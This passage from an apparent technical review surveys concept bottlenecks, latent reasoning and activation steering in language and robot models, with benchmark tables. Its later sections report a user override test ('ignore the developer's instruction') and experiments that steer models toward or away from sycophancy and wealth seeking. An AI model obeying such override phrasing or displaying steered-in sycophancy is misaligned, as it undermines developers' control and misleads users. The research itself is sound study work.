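e = K / ‖K‖

It then adds this direction at every blank position, in every layer from a chosen one onward:

h ← h + γe, where γ = τ / (the largest value of e·W_y for any word y)

The strength γ depends on the concept, while the target τ is the same for all. In the toy example, with τ = 6, "fishing" has its largest effect on "bass", where e·W_y is 3, so γ is 6/3 = 2. "Music" has its largest effect on "guitar", where e·W_y is 4, so γ is 6/4 = 1.5. Adding either direction once to the final vector, at its own strength, would raise the score of the word it affects most by 6 points. The real effect can be quite different, because the method adds the direction in many layers and later layers transform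 it.

This is ordinary activation steering, except that the direction is learned during training rather than estimated afterwards. But the model learns the direction for use after the last layer, and the middle layers may represent the same concept differently. In tests after the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers steered. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such edits in training.

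They therefore included steering in the second stage of training. One new loss trained the module to detect the added concept, and another made words associated with that concept more likely. The researchers then repeated the test, in which another language model scores the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expresses each of 72 random concepts and on how well it reads. The harmonic mean of the two scores is low if either one is low.

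| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the first stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. The first three rows come from the same version of the model, so prompting might also do better on the later version.

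A shorter training run isolated the effect of the new losses. They raised the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, so they improved how well the model wrote under steering more than how closely it followed the steering. The scores measure only topic and fluency, so we can't tell from them whether steering changes what the model infers.

Suppressing a concept also raises the scores of some unrelated words, as in the toy example, where removing "fishing" raised the score of "guitar" by 0.9. When Guide Labs subtracted the concept of publishing, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The company now combines steering away from the concept with a correction that lowers the scores of the words the concept promotes and leaves other words' scores unchanged.

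In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a similar approach reduced harmful answers to a set of dangerous prompts from 80 to 29 per cent without retraining the model. It suppressed concepts linked to harmful answers and copied in the activation pattern of the reply "I cannot help with that". The reduction was larger than the company got by training a Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples. But copying the pattern of a refusal comes close to dictating the output, and may not change the model's goal. Guide Labs doesn't report how often the same edits block harmless requests.

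### A test by outside researchers

The developer ran all of these tests on its own model. Outside researchers had tested Steerling earlier, in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). They used its editing interface to replace predicted concept activations with values they chose, and also tested steering on Qwen 2.5 7B. They concluded that such methods cannot correct language models' errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect.

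One would expect this from edits to a module that acts after the reasoning is over. If the transformer has drawn the wrong conclusion, changing a concept afterwards can make different words more likely but can't make the transformer reason again. The choice of concepts may also have contributed. Only 8 per cent of the concepts in Steerling's library fall under medicine, although the researchers describe the library as medical, so it may lack some of the distinctions their task required.

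### What the design costs

The concept module makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling's parameters. With the same library, the share would be 89 per cent in a model with 10 million parameters and under 1 per cent in the largest models.

To measure the effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the module, using both diffusion and the usual left-to-right method. They conclude that the module worsens the scaling curves by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. Their data leave some doubt about this. Error fell faster with added compute in the models that had the module, though the researchers think this is partly because the library takes up so much of the smallest models. When they extended the curve to Steerling's size, it predicted a loss of 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72.

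At full size, they compared Steerling with other developers' models of roughly the same number of parameters, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training:

| Stage | Steerling's average score | Average of the other models | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| After instruction tuning | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling scores about 10 per cent below the average of the other models, which is a good result for so much less computing. After tuning, it scores about 26 per cent below their average, on a partly different set of tests. The models also differ in their data and later training, so the comparison can't show how much of either gap comes from the concept module. Measuring this would require a second 8-billion-parameter model, trained in the same way but without the module.

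More computing also generally improved the concepts. Across the small models, the module detected labelled concepts more accurately, separated them better from unlabelled ones and relied less on the residual. The words each concept promoted also matched its label better. These trends are encouraging, but none of the four measures tests whether the model reasons with its concepts.

### Putting the concepts between layers

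A bottleneck earlier in the network could affect inference directly. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, place one between two layers of an existing model, so that everything after it has to work from the concepts. They find a direction for each concept by running its name or a short description through the earlier layers and scaling the resulting vector to length 1. These directions form the rows of a matrix M. For an activation h, the concept layer computes

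c = Mh

h′ = M⁺c

The list c holds the strength of each concept, and the pseudoinverse M⁺ turns the strengths back into an activation. The next layer receives only h′, with no residual. A user intervenes by changing an entry of c before the second step. In the researchers' example of a model that assesses credit applications, a user could turn down "politics" to reduce bias.

They tested the method on a six-layer sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector for tasks such as classification. Between the fifth and sixth layers, they replaced each 384-number activation with the strengths of 100 concepts from Wikipedia's category system. They then retrained the last layer to imitate the original model and trained a new classifier on the output for each task.

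| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the concept layer | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.6% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Positive or negative reviews | 90.8% | 90.4% | 94.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 98.3% | 98.4% | 98.9% |

The model lost almost no accuracy, even without a residual. But sorting texts into a few categories requires much less information than writing them. Only one layer follows the bottleneck, so the experiment also provides little evidence about multi-step reasoning. The researchers describe their test of interventions as a proof of concept.

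The accuracy figures don't show that the names are right either. The reconstructed activation h′ is the part of h that lies in the span of the 100 directions, so any other set of directions with the same span would give the same h′. The later layer could therefore be using information spread across several named concepts, which would be another form of leakage.

A stronger test would be to put a concept layer in the middle of a model that writes text, with several layers after it, then repeat the spider-to-ant swap in that layer and see whether the answer changes.

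## Models that predict or plan in a learned concept space

The bottlenecks described so far use concepts that people have named. Other models do most of their computation on units learned in training that are larger or more abstract than words. Designers often call these units concepts, but they use the term for different things. In Meta's Large Concept Model, a concept is the meaning of a sentence, and in ConceptLM it is a code for a stretch of four tokens. In a recent robot model, the unit is a plan, such as which object to pick up. Any of these units could serve as a concept target if people can set it and get the result they wanted, which is a separate requirement from being able to read it.

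### Predicting the next sentence

Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, built a model that predicts text a sentence at a time. It works in four steps:

1. Software splits the text into sentences.
2. An existing encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into one vector. SONAR learned partly by translating, so sentences with the same meaning in different languages get similar vectors.
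3. A transformer reads the vectors so far and predicts the vector of the next sentence.
4. SONAR's decoder turns this vector into words, in any of 200 languages.

The researchers trained only the transformer in step 3. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared distance between the predicted vector x̂ and the true one:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖²

Training a model to predict the next sentence's vector with the lowest average error works badly because a text can continue in many ways. If "She opened the door" and "She ran away" are equally likely to come next, the best prediction by this measure is the midpoint between their vectors, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. Versions that use diffusion work better. Training adds random noise to the true vector, and the model learns to recover the original from the noisy version and the preceding sentences. To generate a sentence,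 the model starts from pure noise and removes it over 40 steps, which lets it produce one of the possible continuations instead of their average.

Barrault and colleagues compared these versions with an ordinary word-by-word model trained on the same data. Each model wrote stories on request. ROUGE-L measured the stories' overlap with reference stories, and a separate model scored their coherence from 0 to 1.

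| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence model, squared distance | 1.6 billion | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| Sentence model, best codebook version | 1.6 billion | 30.9 | 0.85 |
| Sentence model, diffusion | 1.6 billion | 33.4 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary language model | 1.4 billion | 34.9 | 0.98 |

The ordinary model did slightly better. A later sentence model with 7 billion parameters got higher ROUGE-L scores than Llama-3.1-8B for summaries on two sets of news articles, but a classifier rated its sentences as much less fluent. The researchers suggest that such classifiers favour text written by language models. This may partly explain the low rating on the first set, where human summaries also scored below Llama's, but on the second set human summaries scored 0.99 for fluency and the sentence model's scored 0.68.

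### Reading and setting a sentence vector

These units are unusually easy to read because the decoder turns each one into a sentence. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on English, could also summarise news in Vietnamese, Burmese and Hausa, which is good evidence that the units represent meaning.

The decoded sentence may still differ from what the model predicted. To check this, Barrault and colleagues decoded each predicted vector, encoded the resulting sentence again, and measured how far the predicted and re-encoded vectors each were from the vector of the true next sentence. For the squared-distance model, the distance on short stories rose from 0.177 to 0.237, so the decoder had evidently replaced vectors that matched no real sentence with nearby ones that did. For one of the diffusion models, the distance barely changed, from 0.233 to 0.231.

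Some vectors are also fragile, meaning that a little noise changes the decoded text completely. The most fragile 5 per cent mostly came from links, references, identification codes and numbers, so a target that includes an exact figure may not decode reliably.

A person can set a unit by encoding a sentence and inserting its vector into the sequence, but this does little more than typing the sentence into an ordinary model's prompt. The design makes the inputs and outputs of each step readable. However, the transformer's layers have no labelled units, so it is no easier to see how it gets from the earlier sentences to the next one than in any other transformer.

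One extension gives the model something closer to a goal, a "plan concept" that it predicts at each paragraph break. This is a single vector for a short description of what should come next, and the model conditions on it when writing the paragraph. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the descriptions for training and also judged the results. It gave the planning model 2.82 out of 5 for coherence and an equally large model without plans 2.74, a small but statistically significant difference. The experiment didn't replace one plan with another, which would have tested whether the paragraph follows the plan.

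Later work has kept the same sentence vectors. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) drops the diffusion process and trains the model to give the actual words high probability, at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers report competitive text but no fundamentally new abilities. Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026) mapped images and video into the same space in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*.

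### Codes for four tokens at a time

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, kept word-by-word writing but added a prediction about the next few words. Their model, ConceptLM, averages the vectors of every four tokens into one. Two extra transformer layers read these averages and predict the next one, ĉ. The model adds ĉ to the vectors of the tokens it is about to process, and the remaining layers predict the words:

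h′ = h + ĉ

This has the same form as steering, except that the model supplies the vector itself.

The prediction has to be a mixture of learned codes. The model cuts each vector into segments, often 12 or more, and each segment has a codebook of 64 entries. If two entries are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the model gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, that segment of ĉ is (0.7, 0.3). Training adds up three losses:

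loss = error in the next word + ‖ĉ − c‖² + error of the codebooks

Here c is the true average for the next four tokens. The last term moves the codebook entries toward the averages that occur in practice.

The fair comparison is with an ordinary model that has two extra layers of the usual kind, so that both have about the same number of parameters. ContextLM, an earlier model, also predicts ahead in chunks but has no codebooks. These are average accuracies in per cent:

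| Base model | Ordinary, two extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 355 million | 41.4 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 42.8 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 43.5 | 45.0 | 45.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion (other tests) | 47.2 | not tested | 47.6 |

ConceptLM is consistently better than the ordinary model, but most of the gain seems to come from predicting ahead, since ContextLM does nearly as well without codes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, which the researchers only trained further, continuing the usual training without extra layers gave 47.5.

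It is doubtful whether the codes should be called concepts. In the main GPT-2 versions, the averaging happens before the first layer, so c is close to an average of four word vectors. The codes also don't force the model to summarise, because twelve codebooks with 64 entries each allow 64¹², or about 5 × 10²¹, combinations, more than the roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences possible with a vocabulary of 50,000. Because the model mixes entries instead of choosing one, there is no single code to look up or switch.

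Liu and colleagues found that the model uses nearly all of its codes. That rules out a common failure in which a model uses only a few entries, but it doesn't show what, if anything, the codes mean. The researchers don't report which texts select a given code, or whether changing the code changes the following words to match. In a smaller model, cutting each codebook from 256 entries to 8 lowered average accuracy only from 40.3 to 40.0 per cent, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on having many codes.

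### Reasoning without words

Language models usually solve harder problems by writing out steps, which people can read and edit. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, replaced those steps with vectors. After the model reads a question, their method, Coconut, feeds the final-layer vector at the last position back in as the next input, instead of first turning it into a word as usual. It repeats this a fixed number of times, and then the model returns to writing.

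The model first learns to write full solutions, such as "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17, 17 − 2 = 15". Then one or two vectors replace the first step, and the model learns to write the rest. Later steps are replaced in the same way until only the answer remains in words. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the first vector has to help predict that text but doesn't have to represent 12.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 in several ways and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8k) and on ProsQA, a puzzle about finding a path through statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus".

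| Training | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same schedule, meaningless pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On mathematics, the vectors score about 10 percentage points higher than pause tokens, but written steps score higher still. On the puzzle, Coconut and the pause tokens both beat written steps by a wide margin. That improvement must come from the gradual training schedule, since the pause tokens carry no intermediate results.

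This matters for the paper's best-known claim, that the vectors hold several possible paths at once and narrow them down like a search. Hao and colleagues made the model switch to words early and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next step. In one puzzle, it favoured "lempus" with a probability of 0.33 after one vector, then gave 0.87 to a step on a different branch after two. That fits a search that keeps several paths open, but it would also fit a model that is unsure at first and works out the answer with more computation. On mathematics problems, they found that the first vector often decodes to numbers that occur in the calculation, which is better evidence that the vector carries content.

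A stronger test is to change the vectors. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that perturbing Coconut's vectors has little effect on its answers, and concludes that they serve mainly as placeholders. The vectors also lie far from any word's vector, so comparing them with the vocabulary reveals little. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models that reason about images with such vectors, and found that in each model, at least one kind of uninformative replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged.

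Some successors tie the vectors more closely to language. CODI, which *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines alongside Coconut, trains a model to match the activations of another that writes its steps. SoftThinking, as *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes it, feeds back a mixture of word vectors, weighted by the probability of each word:

input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

A person can at least read this mixture, because the model has already computed the probabilities. If the mixture is 60 per cent "add" and 40 per cent "subtract", the person can see both options but not what the later layers do with them.

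### A robot that samples a plan before it moves

If a robot is told to pick up one of two identical cubes, a model trained to predict a single plan by minimizing squared distance will aim between them, for the same reason that the simplest sentence model produced nonsense. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a plan generator to π₀, an existing model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, so that it can draw from a range of plans. A plan z is a short list of numbers, such as the position of the cube to grasp.

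The generator starts from random numbers z₀ and moves them toward a plan in a few steps. At each step, a small network v gives the direction, based on c, which is π₀'s representation of the scene and instruction:

z ← z + Δt · v(z, t, c)

In training, the network receives points on the straight line between random noise and the plan from a demonstration, and it learns to output the plan minus the noise. If the noise is 2 and the demonstrated cube is at position 10, the difference is 8, and four equal steps lead from 2 through 4, 6 and 8 to 10. Different starting noise may lead to the other cube. A projector turns the finished plan into eight vectors, which join the image and instruction as input to the part of π₀ that produces movements.

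To request a particular cube y, the researchers train a classifier q that estimates from a half-finished plan which cube it is heading for. They then add the direction that makes y more likely, with strength w:

v′ = v + w ∇ log q(y | z, t, c)

With this guidance, π₀ went for the requested cube in 94 per cent of attempts, up from 48 per cent. Applying the same kind of guidance to π₀'s movements instead of its plan gave no reliable improvement.

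That comparison is uneven. The two versions of π₀ had different extra weights, and the classifier for movements predicted which cube a half-finished movement was heading for with only 49 to 57 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, so it provided almost no useful guidance. In a more controlled test, Cercola and colleagues trained one small action model from scratch and changed only whether they steered the plan or the movements. Steering the plan worked better in 38 of 40 layouts. This is good evidence that the choice of cube is easier to control where a few numbers represent it than after it has spread over many movements. Cercola and colleagues also tried steering a single fixed reasoning vector of the Coconut type, but this had almost no effect.

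A model can learn two valid plans and still offer no way to choose between them. Cercola and colleagues trained another planner to propose several candidate plans. When it always returned the most probable candidate, nobody could steer it. When it sampled among the candidates instead, using the same weights, it covered both valid plans in 90 per cent of cases and responded to requests.

The plans also allow a limited form of retargeting. Without retraining the generator, the researchers sampled several plans, scored them by a new criterion and favoured those that scored well. In one task, the robot had learned to move three objects in any order, and the new criterion was a short total path. In another, grasping failed on a wider can, so the scoring favoured plans that pushed it. This is close to replacing the goal of a search, but Rohin Shah's objection about the ten profit-making plans applies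 here too. The robot could switch to pushing only because its demonstrations had included pushing.

### When the robot ignores its plan

Setting the plan has little effect if the action model can guess the decision from the scene. Cercola and colleagues measure this redundancy as

R = 1 − H / ln m

where m is the number of options and H is the average uncertainty of a probe that predicts the decision from c. With two equally likely options, H is ln 2 and R is 0. If the probe can always tell, H is 0 and R is 1.

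They tested the idea on a robot that picks up one of two bowls. In the original demonstrations, the scene often gave away which bowl came next, and R was 0.47. Among its successful grasps, the trained robot followed the plan 90 per cent of the time when the plan was for the first bowl, but only 29 per cent when it was for the second. They then replaced the demonstrations with pairs that showed both choices in the same scene, which reduced R to 0. The figures rose to 97 and 67 per cent.

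The result suggests that when a network reads a concept from somewhere other than the place an experimenter has edited, a practical remedy is to train it on data in which the other sources don't give the answer. However, adding the plan input still made the robot worse at grasping. All of these experiments took place in simulation, mostly on tasks that the researchers built to have more than one good answer.

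In the main experiments, people chose what the numbers in a plan stood for. To see whether that was necessary, Cercola and colleagues trained a network to compress the path of the robot's hand into two numbers, without labels for objects or choices. Neither number has an evident meaning. Steering in this space made π₀ go for the requested cube in 78 per cent of attempts, compared with 50 per cent for the original model. A direct comparison found no reliable difference from the hand-designed plans. People can therefore control a plan they can't read, as long as they have labelled examples to train the classifier. A request with no labelled examples, such as keeping the hand away from a glass, would need a new classifier.

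## How reliably steering toward a concept works

A robot told to pick one of two cubes succeeds if it reaches for the requested one. Success is harder to define for a language model that writes whole answers. Suppose a travel company steers its assistant toward "trains". Steering should work on most inputs, so that nearly all customers hear about trains, and change little else, so that the prices stay correct. It should work at a range of strengths, because nobody can tune the strength for every question. It should also work in new contexts, such as a conversation in Korean, and last through long outputs, so that a ten-day itinerary doesn't return to flights by day three. The company could instead write "recommend trains" in the assistant's instructions, so steering should also be compared with prompting.

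### The AxBench comparison

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the same task. A model receives an ordinary instruction and has to follow it while working in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

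score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that only repeats "bridge bridge bridge" scores 0 however clearly it expresses the concept. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5.

The researchers tested Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The methods that need labelled data had 144 examples per concept, half of them containing it. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, picked the best strength on five of them and reported the score on the other five. These are the averages over the two layers:

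| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to activations in several layers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA, a small set of extra weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
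| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, but steering along a single direction did not. The two simplest ways of finding a direction did worst in this table, and they supply many of the concept targets in interpretability research.

AxBench has weaknesses that probably made sparse autoencoders look worse than they are. Its concepts came from automatic labels for the autoencoders' features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels often describe individual words and miss broader ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are often very narrow and aren't organised by subject or level of detail. Like the tests of Steerling, AxBench evaluates only the text, not whether the model reasons from the concept.

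### Narrowing the gap with prompting

Some of the same researchers soon improved on these results in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) by changing how they trained the direction. Earlier methods simply made text containing the concept more likely. The new method, RePS, trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one containing the concept and one ordinary. It aims to make the answer with the concept more likely than the ordinary one when the direction is added, and less likely when it is removed.

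On Gemma-2-2B, LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS beat prompting. On the two larger models, prompting beat a single vector trained with RePS. Prompting scored 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.89 for the vector at its better layer, and 1.55 on the newer Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.27 for the vector.

The vector worked better than a written instruction when users tried to override the developer. In one test, the developer wanted to keep a concept out of the model's answers, and the user told the model to ignore the developer's instruction. On Gemma-3-27B, a written instruction placed before the user's message scored 0.28 out of 2, while the vector scored 0.73. Better models follow instructions more closely, including instructions to ignore earlier ones.

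Sparse autoencoders also did better with better labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features with the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels and a separate strength for each feature, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but still scored below prompting. Part of the improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with tags such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen still call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

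*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes a further improvement, PSR, which varies the steering strength from token to token, as prompting seems to do. In later tests, a version of PSR that acts at every layer beat prompting on AxBench's measures.

### What else changes

Those later tests, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), compared 23 methods on 15 measures, including exam knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. On both Gemma-2 models, no activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also causing larger side effects on average. This average weights 11 side effects equally, but the ranking of methods varies by side effect, so a developer who cares about only one might choose differently.

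The results on Gemma-2-2B show the cost. The first three columns use the same 0 to 2 ratings as AxBench, and the last shows how much of the overall improvement remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
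| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Answers steered with PSR expressed the concept about a third more strongly than answers from the prompt, but they lost more than four times as much relevance. In Guide Labs' tests of Steerling, text quality also fell when the concept was expressed more strongly.

Some side effects of steering are improvements. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the directions for different concepts overlap, because the sign of the direction shouldn't matter if steering merely disturbed the model.

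Steering a model toward even a narrow grammatical target can change the topic of its output. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered two models toward a verb tense (past, present or future) or an aspect, which distinguishes "she drives" from "she is driving". When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for a sentence, it described the sun setting over the ocean, but when they steered it toward the present tense, it wrote about a 25-year-old vegetarian.

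Steering changed the subject matter less when the prompt already fixed the content. On a similarity scale where identical sentences score 1, steered and unsteered outputs averaged 0.56 when the model wrote freely and 0.77 when it had to put a given sentence into another tense. The result also depended on the timing of the steering. When applied just before the verb, it changed "It is snowing" to "It was snowing", but when applied only to the last tokens, it produced "It was a day".

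### How strongly to steer

A steering strength that works on one model may have no effect on another. Klerings and colleagues needed values between 5 and 25 on Llama but between 100 and 250 on Qwen-2.5-7B, probably because Qwen's activations are larger. In AxBench, increasing the strength always made answers less relevant, and in the earlier layers it also stopped making the concept more prominent in the answers after a point.

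Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured this range on conflicting instructions. For example, the developer's system prompt demands the present tense and the user demands the past. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always sides with the user. The researchers trained a probe on each of four such conflicts to predict which side would win, averaged the four probe directions and added a multiple of the result at layer 12:

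| Strength | Followed the developer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% |
| 5 | 39.5% |
| 6 | 45.6% |
| 7 | 53.0% |
| 10 | severe repetition |

These percentages exclude broken text. With another direction, the raw compliance rate was 27.6 per cent, but 98.3 per cent of the outputs were repetition loops.

Steering can distort the content of an answer well before the text becomes incoherent. At strength 5, the model answered a request for ways to save money on a tight budget with "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The automatic check counted this as a success because it looked mainly for past-tense verbs and found none. In another case, the steered model began with "Hello" as the developer required, then said it couldn't engage in conversation before giving a shorter explanation of photosynthesis.

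Many published success rates also depend on a search for good settings. AxBench picks a new strength for every concept, and Klerings and colleagues report the best combination of layer and strength for each task. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is stricter because it chooses one strength on separate data and keeps it for all later tests, which is closer to what a developer can do with new questions.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

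A direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering a model toward it. In AxBench, linear probes had an AUC of 0.94 for detecting concepts but a steering score of only 0.10. Choosing the sparse-autoencoder feature that best detected each concept raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.92 but made steering slightly worse.

Adding a concept detector's weights to an activation can change more than the concept, because the detector has to cancel out whatever else affects the activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the concept's strength plus the topic's strength, and the second is the topic's strength alone. The best detector has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves exactly the concept's strength. But raising only the concept by 1 changes the activation by (1, 0). Adding the detector's weights instead raises the concept by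 2 and lowers the topic by 1.

Another reason is that some features mainly register what the model has read. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call these input features and distinguish them from output features, which affect what the model writes. They first use the logit lens to list the 20 words that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and compute

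output score = (1 − r/V) × p, minus the same quantity without amplification

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked word on the list, r is its rank, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If amplification makes "hair" the most likely next word with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

A feature for "primary" in layer 8 of Gemma-2 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had a low input score and a high output score, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features with high input scores were common in the first half of the model, and features with high output scores were common in the last third. Few features scored high on both.

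Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, but this is relative to AxBench's lower published scores, so the filter itself accounts for less. Filtering also discards many concepts. In a sample of features from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent, and a developer whose concept is among them has to find another steering direction.

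Later studies disagree about how much this distinction matters for choosing features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several methods and tasks that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering. But Jørgensen and Hansen found that the output score helped only modestly once they had carefully matched features to human tags. A good detector may steer well if its label is right, though detection accuracy alone doesn't guarantee good steering. On the conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the two outcomes at layer 12 raised compliance only to 15.6 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the average of the four probes.

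The output score also measures only whether a feature makes the model produce certain words. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, and those are the layers where Claude used the concept "spider" to look up a number of legs. A developer who wants the model to reason from a concept could discard the right feature by keeping only features with high output scores.

### Steering by predicted behaviour

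Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and their behaviour often isn't fixed when they start. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue that controlling a model requires features that predict what it will do, whereas ordinary steering directions detect a behaviour in text it has already written.

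To find features that predict a model's behaviour, researchers stopped a response after each sentence, let the model finish it ten times and recorded how often a given behaviour followed. They then trained probes to predict this rate from the activations at the end of the sentence. Across four models and six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, the probes identified the more likely outcome with 64 to 91 per cent accuracy. Probes trained only on final answers did much worse early in the reasoning but caught up once the answer appeared.

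One steering method has the model generate several candidates for its next sentence. A probe scores each one, and the software keeps the candidate that makes the target behaviour most or least likely, without changing the model's activations. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 70 per cent to 14 per cent when steering against sycophancy and rose to 94 per cent when steering toward it.

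The new method improved on ordinary steering mainly in the quality of the text. On the DeepSeek model, its effect was stronger for three behaviours, about equal for one and slightly weaker for two. But perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, rose in only 1 of 12 cases, compared with 9 of 12 for ordinary steering. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, ordinary steering was stronger for three behaviours but broke nearly every output for the other three, where the new method still worked. When the researchers used the new method to steer gpt-oss-20b toward wealth seeking, they still had to discard 18 per cent of the responses for not following the required format.

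These results don't establish that prediction features make better targets for editing, because the researchers changed both the kind of feature and the method of steering. Choosing among sentences the model has written will preserve fluency whichever probe is used. A direct test would add a prediction direction to the activations and compare it with a detection direction at the same strength. Selection also requires generating several times as much text, and it is limited to sentences the model would write without edits to its activations.

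### New contexts and long outputs

A steering method can keep its intended effect in other languages but become less useful, so a developer who checked only for the concept would miss most of the problem. For most methods Yang and colleagues tested, the concept appeared about as often outside English. However, 11 of the 13 methods they compared on the 2B model, including both kinds of prompting, reduced relevance more in other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more.

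There is less evidence on long outputs. AxBench stops each answer at 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, and the tense experiments steer single sentences. The RePS tests on Gemma-3 allowed 768 tokens, but a single score for the whole answer doesn't reveal whether the concept fades toward the end. The hardest test so far is on the reasoning models, because Kortukov and colleagues added the ordinary steering vector at every generated token. The broken outputs from gpt-oss-20b suggest that keeping the text intact can be as hard as keeping the concept present.

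### Inputs on which steering fails

Success also varies greatly from one input to another. Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tan and colleagues, which found that steering is sensitive to individual examples and prompt conditions. An average can therefore hide inputs on which steering backfires. If steering makes a behaviour 20 percentage points more likely on 80 inputs and 10 points less likely on the other 20, the average is still a gain of 14 points.

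How often steering succeeds depends heavily on the task, even when the concept stays the same. In Klerings and colleagues' experiments, when the model could write anything, steering produced an intact sentence in the intended tense 94 per cent of the time on Llama and 96 per cent on Qwen. When the prompt called for a different tense, the best result was 73 per cent. For aspect, the success rate fell as low as 18 per cent.

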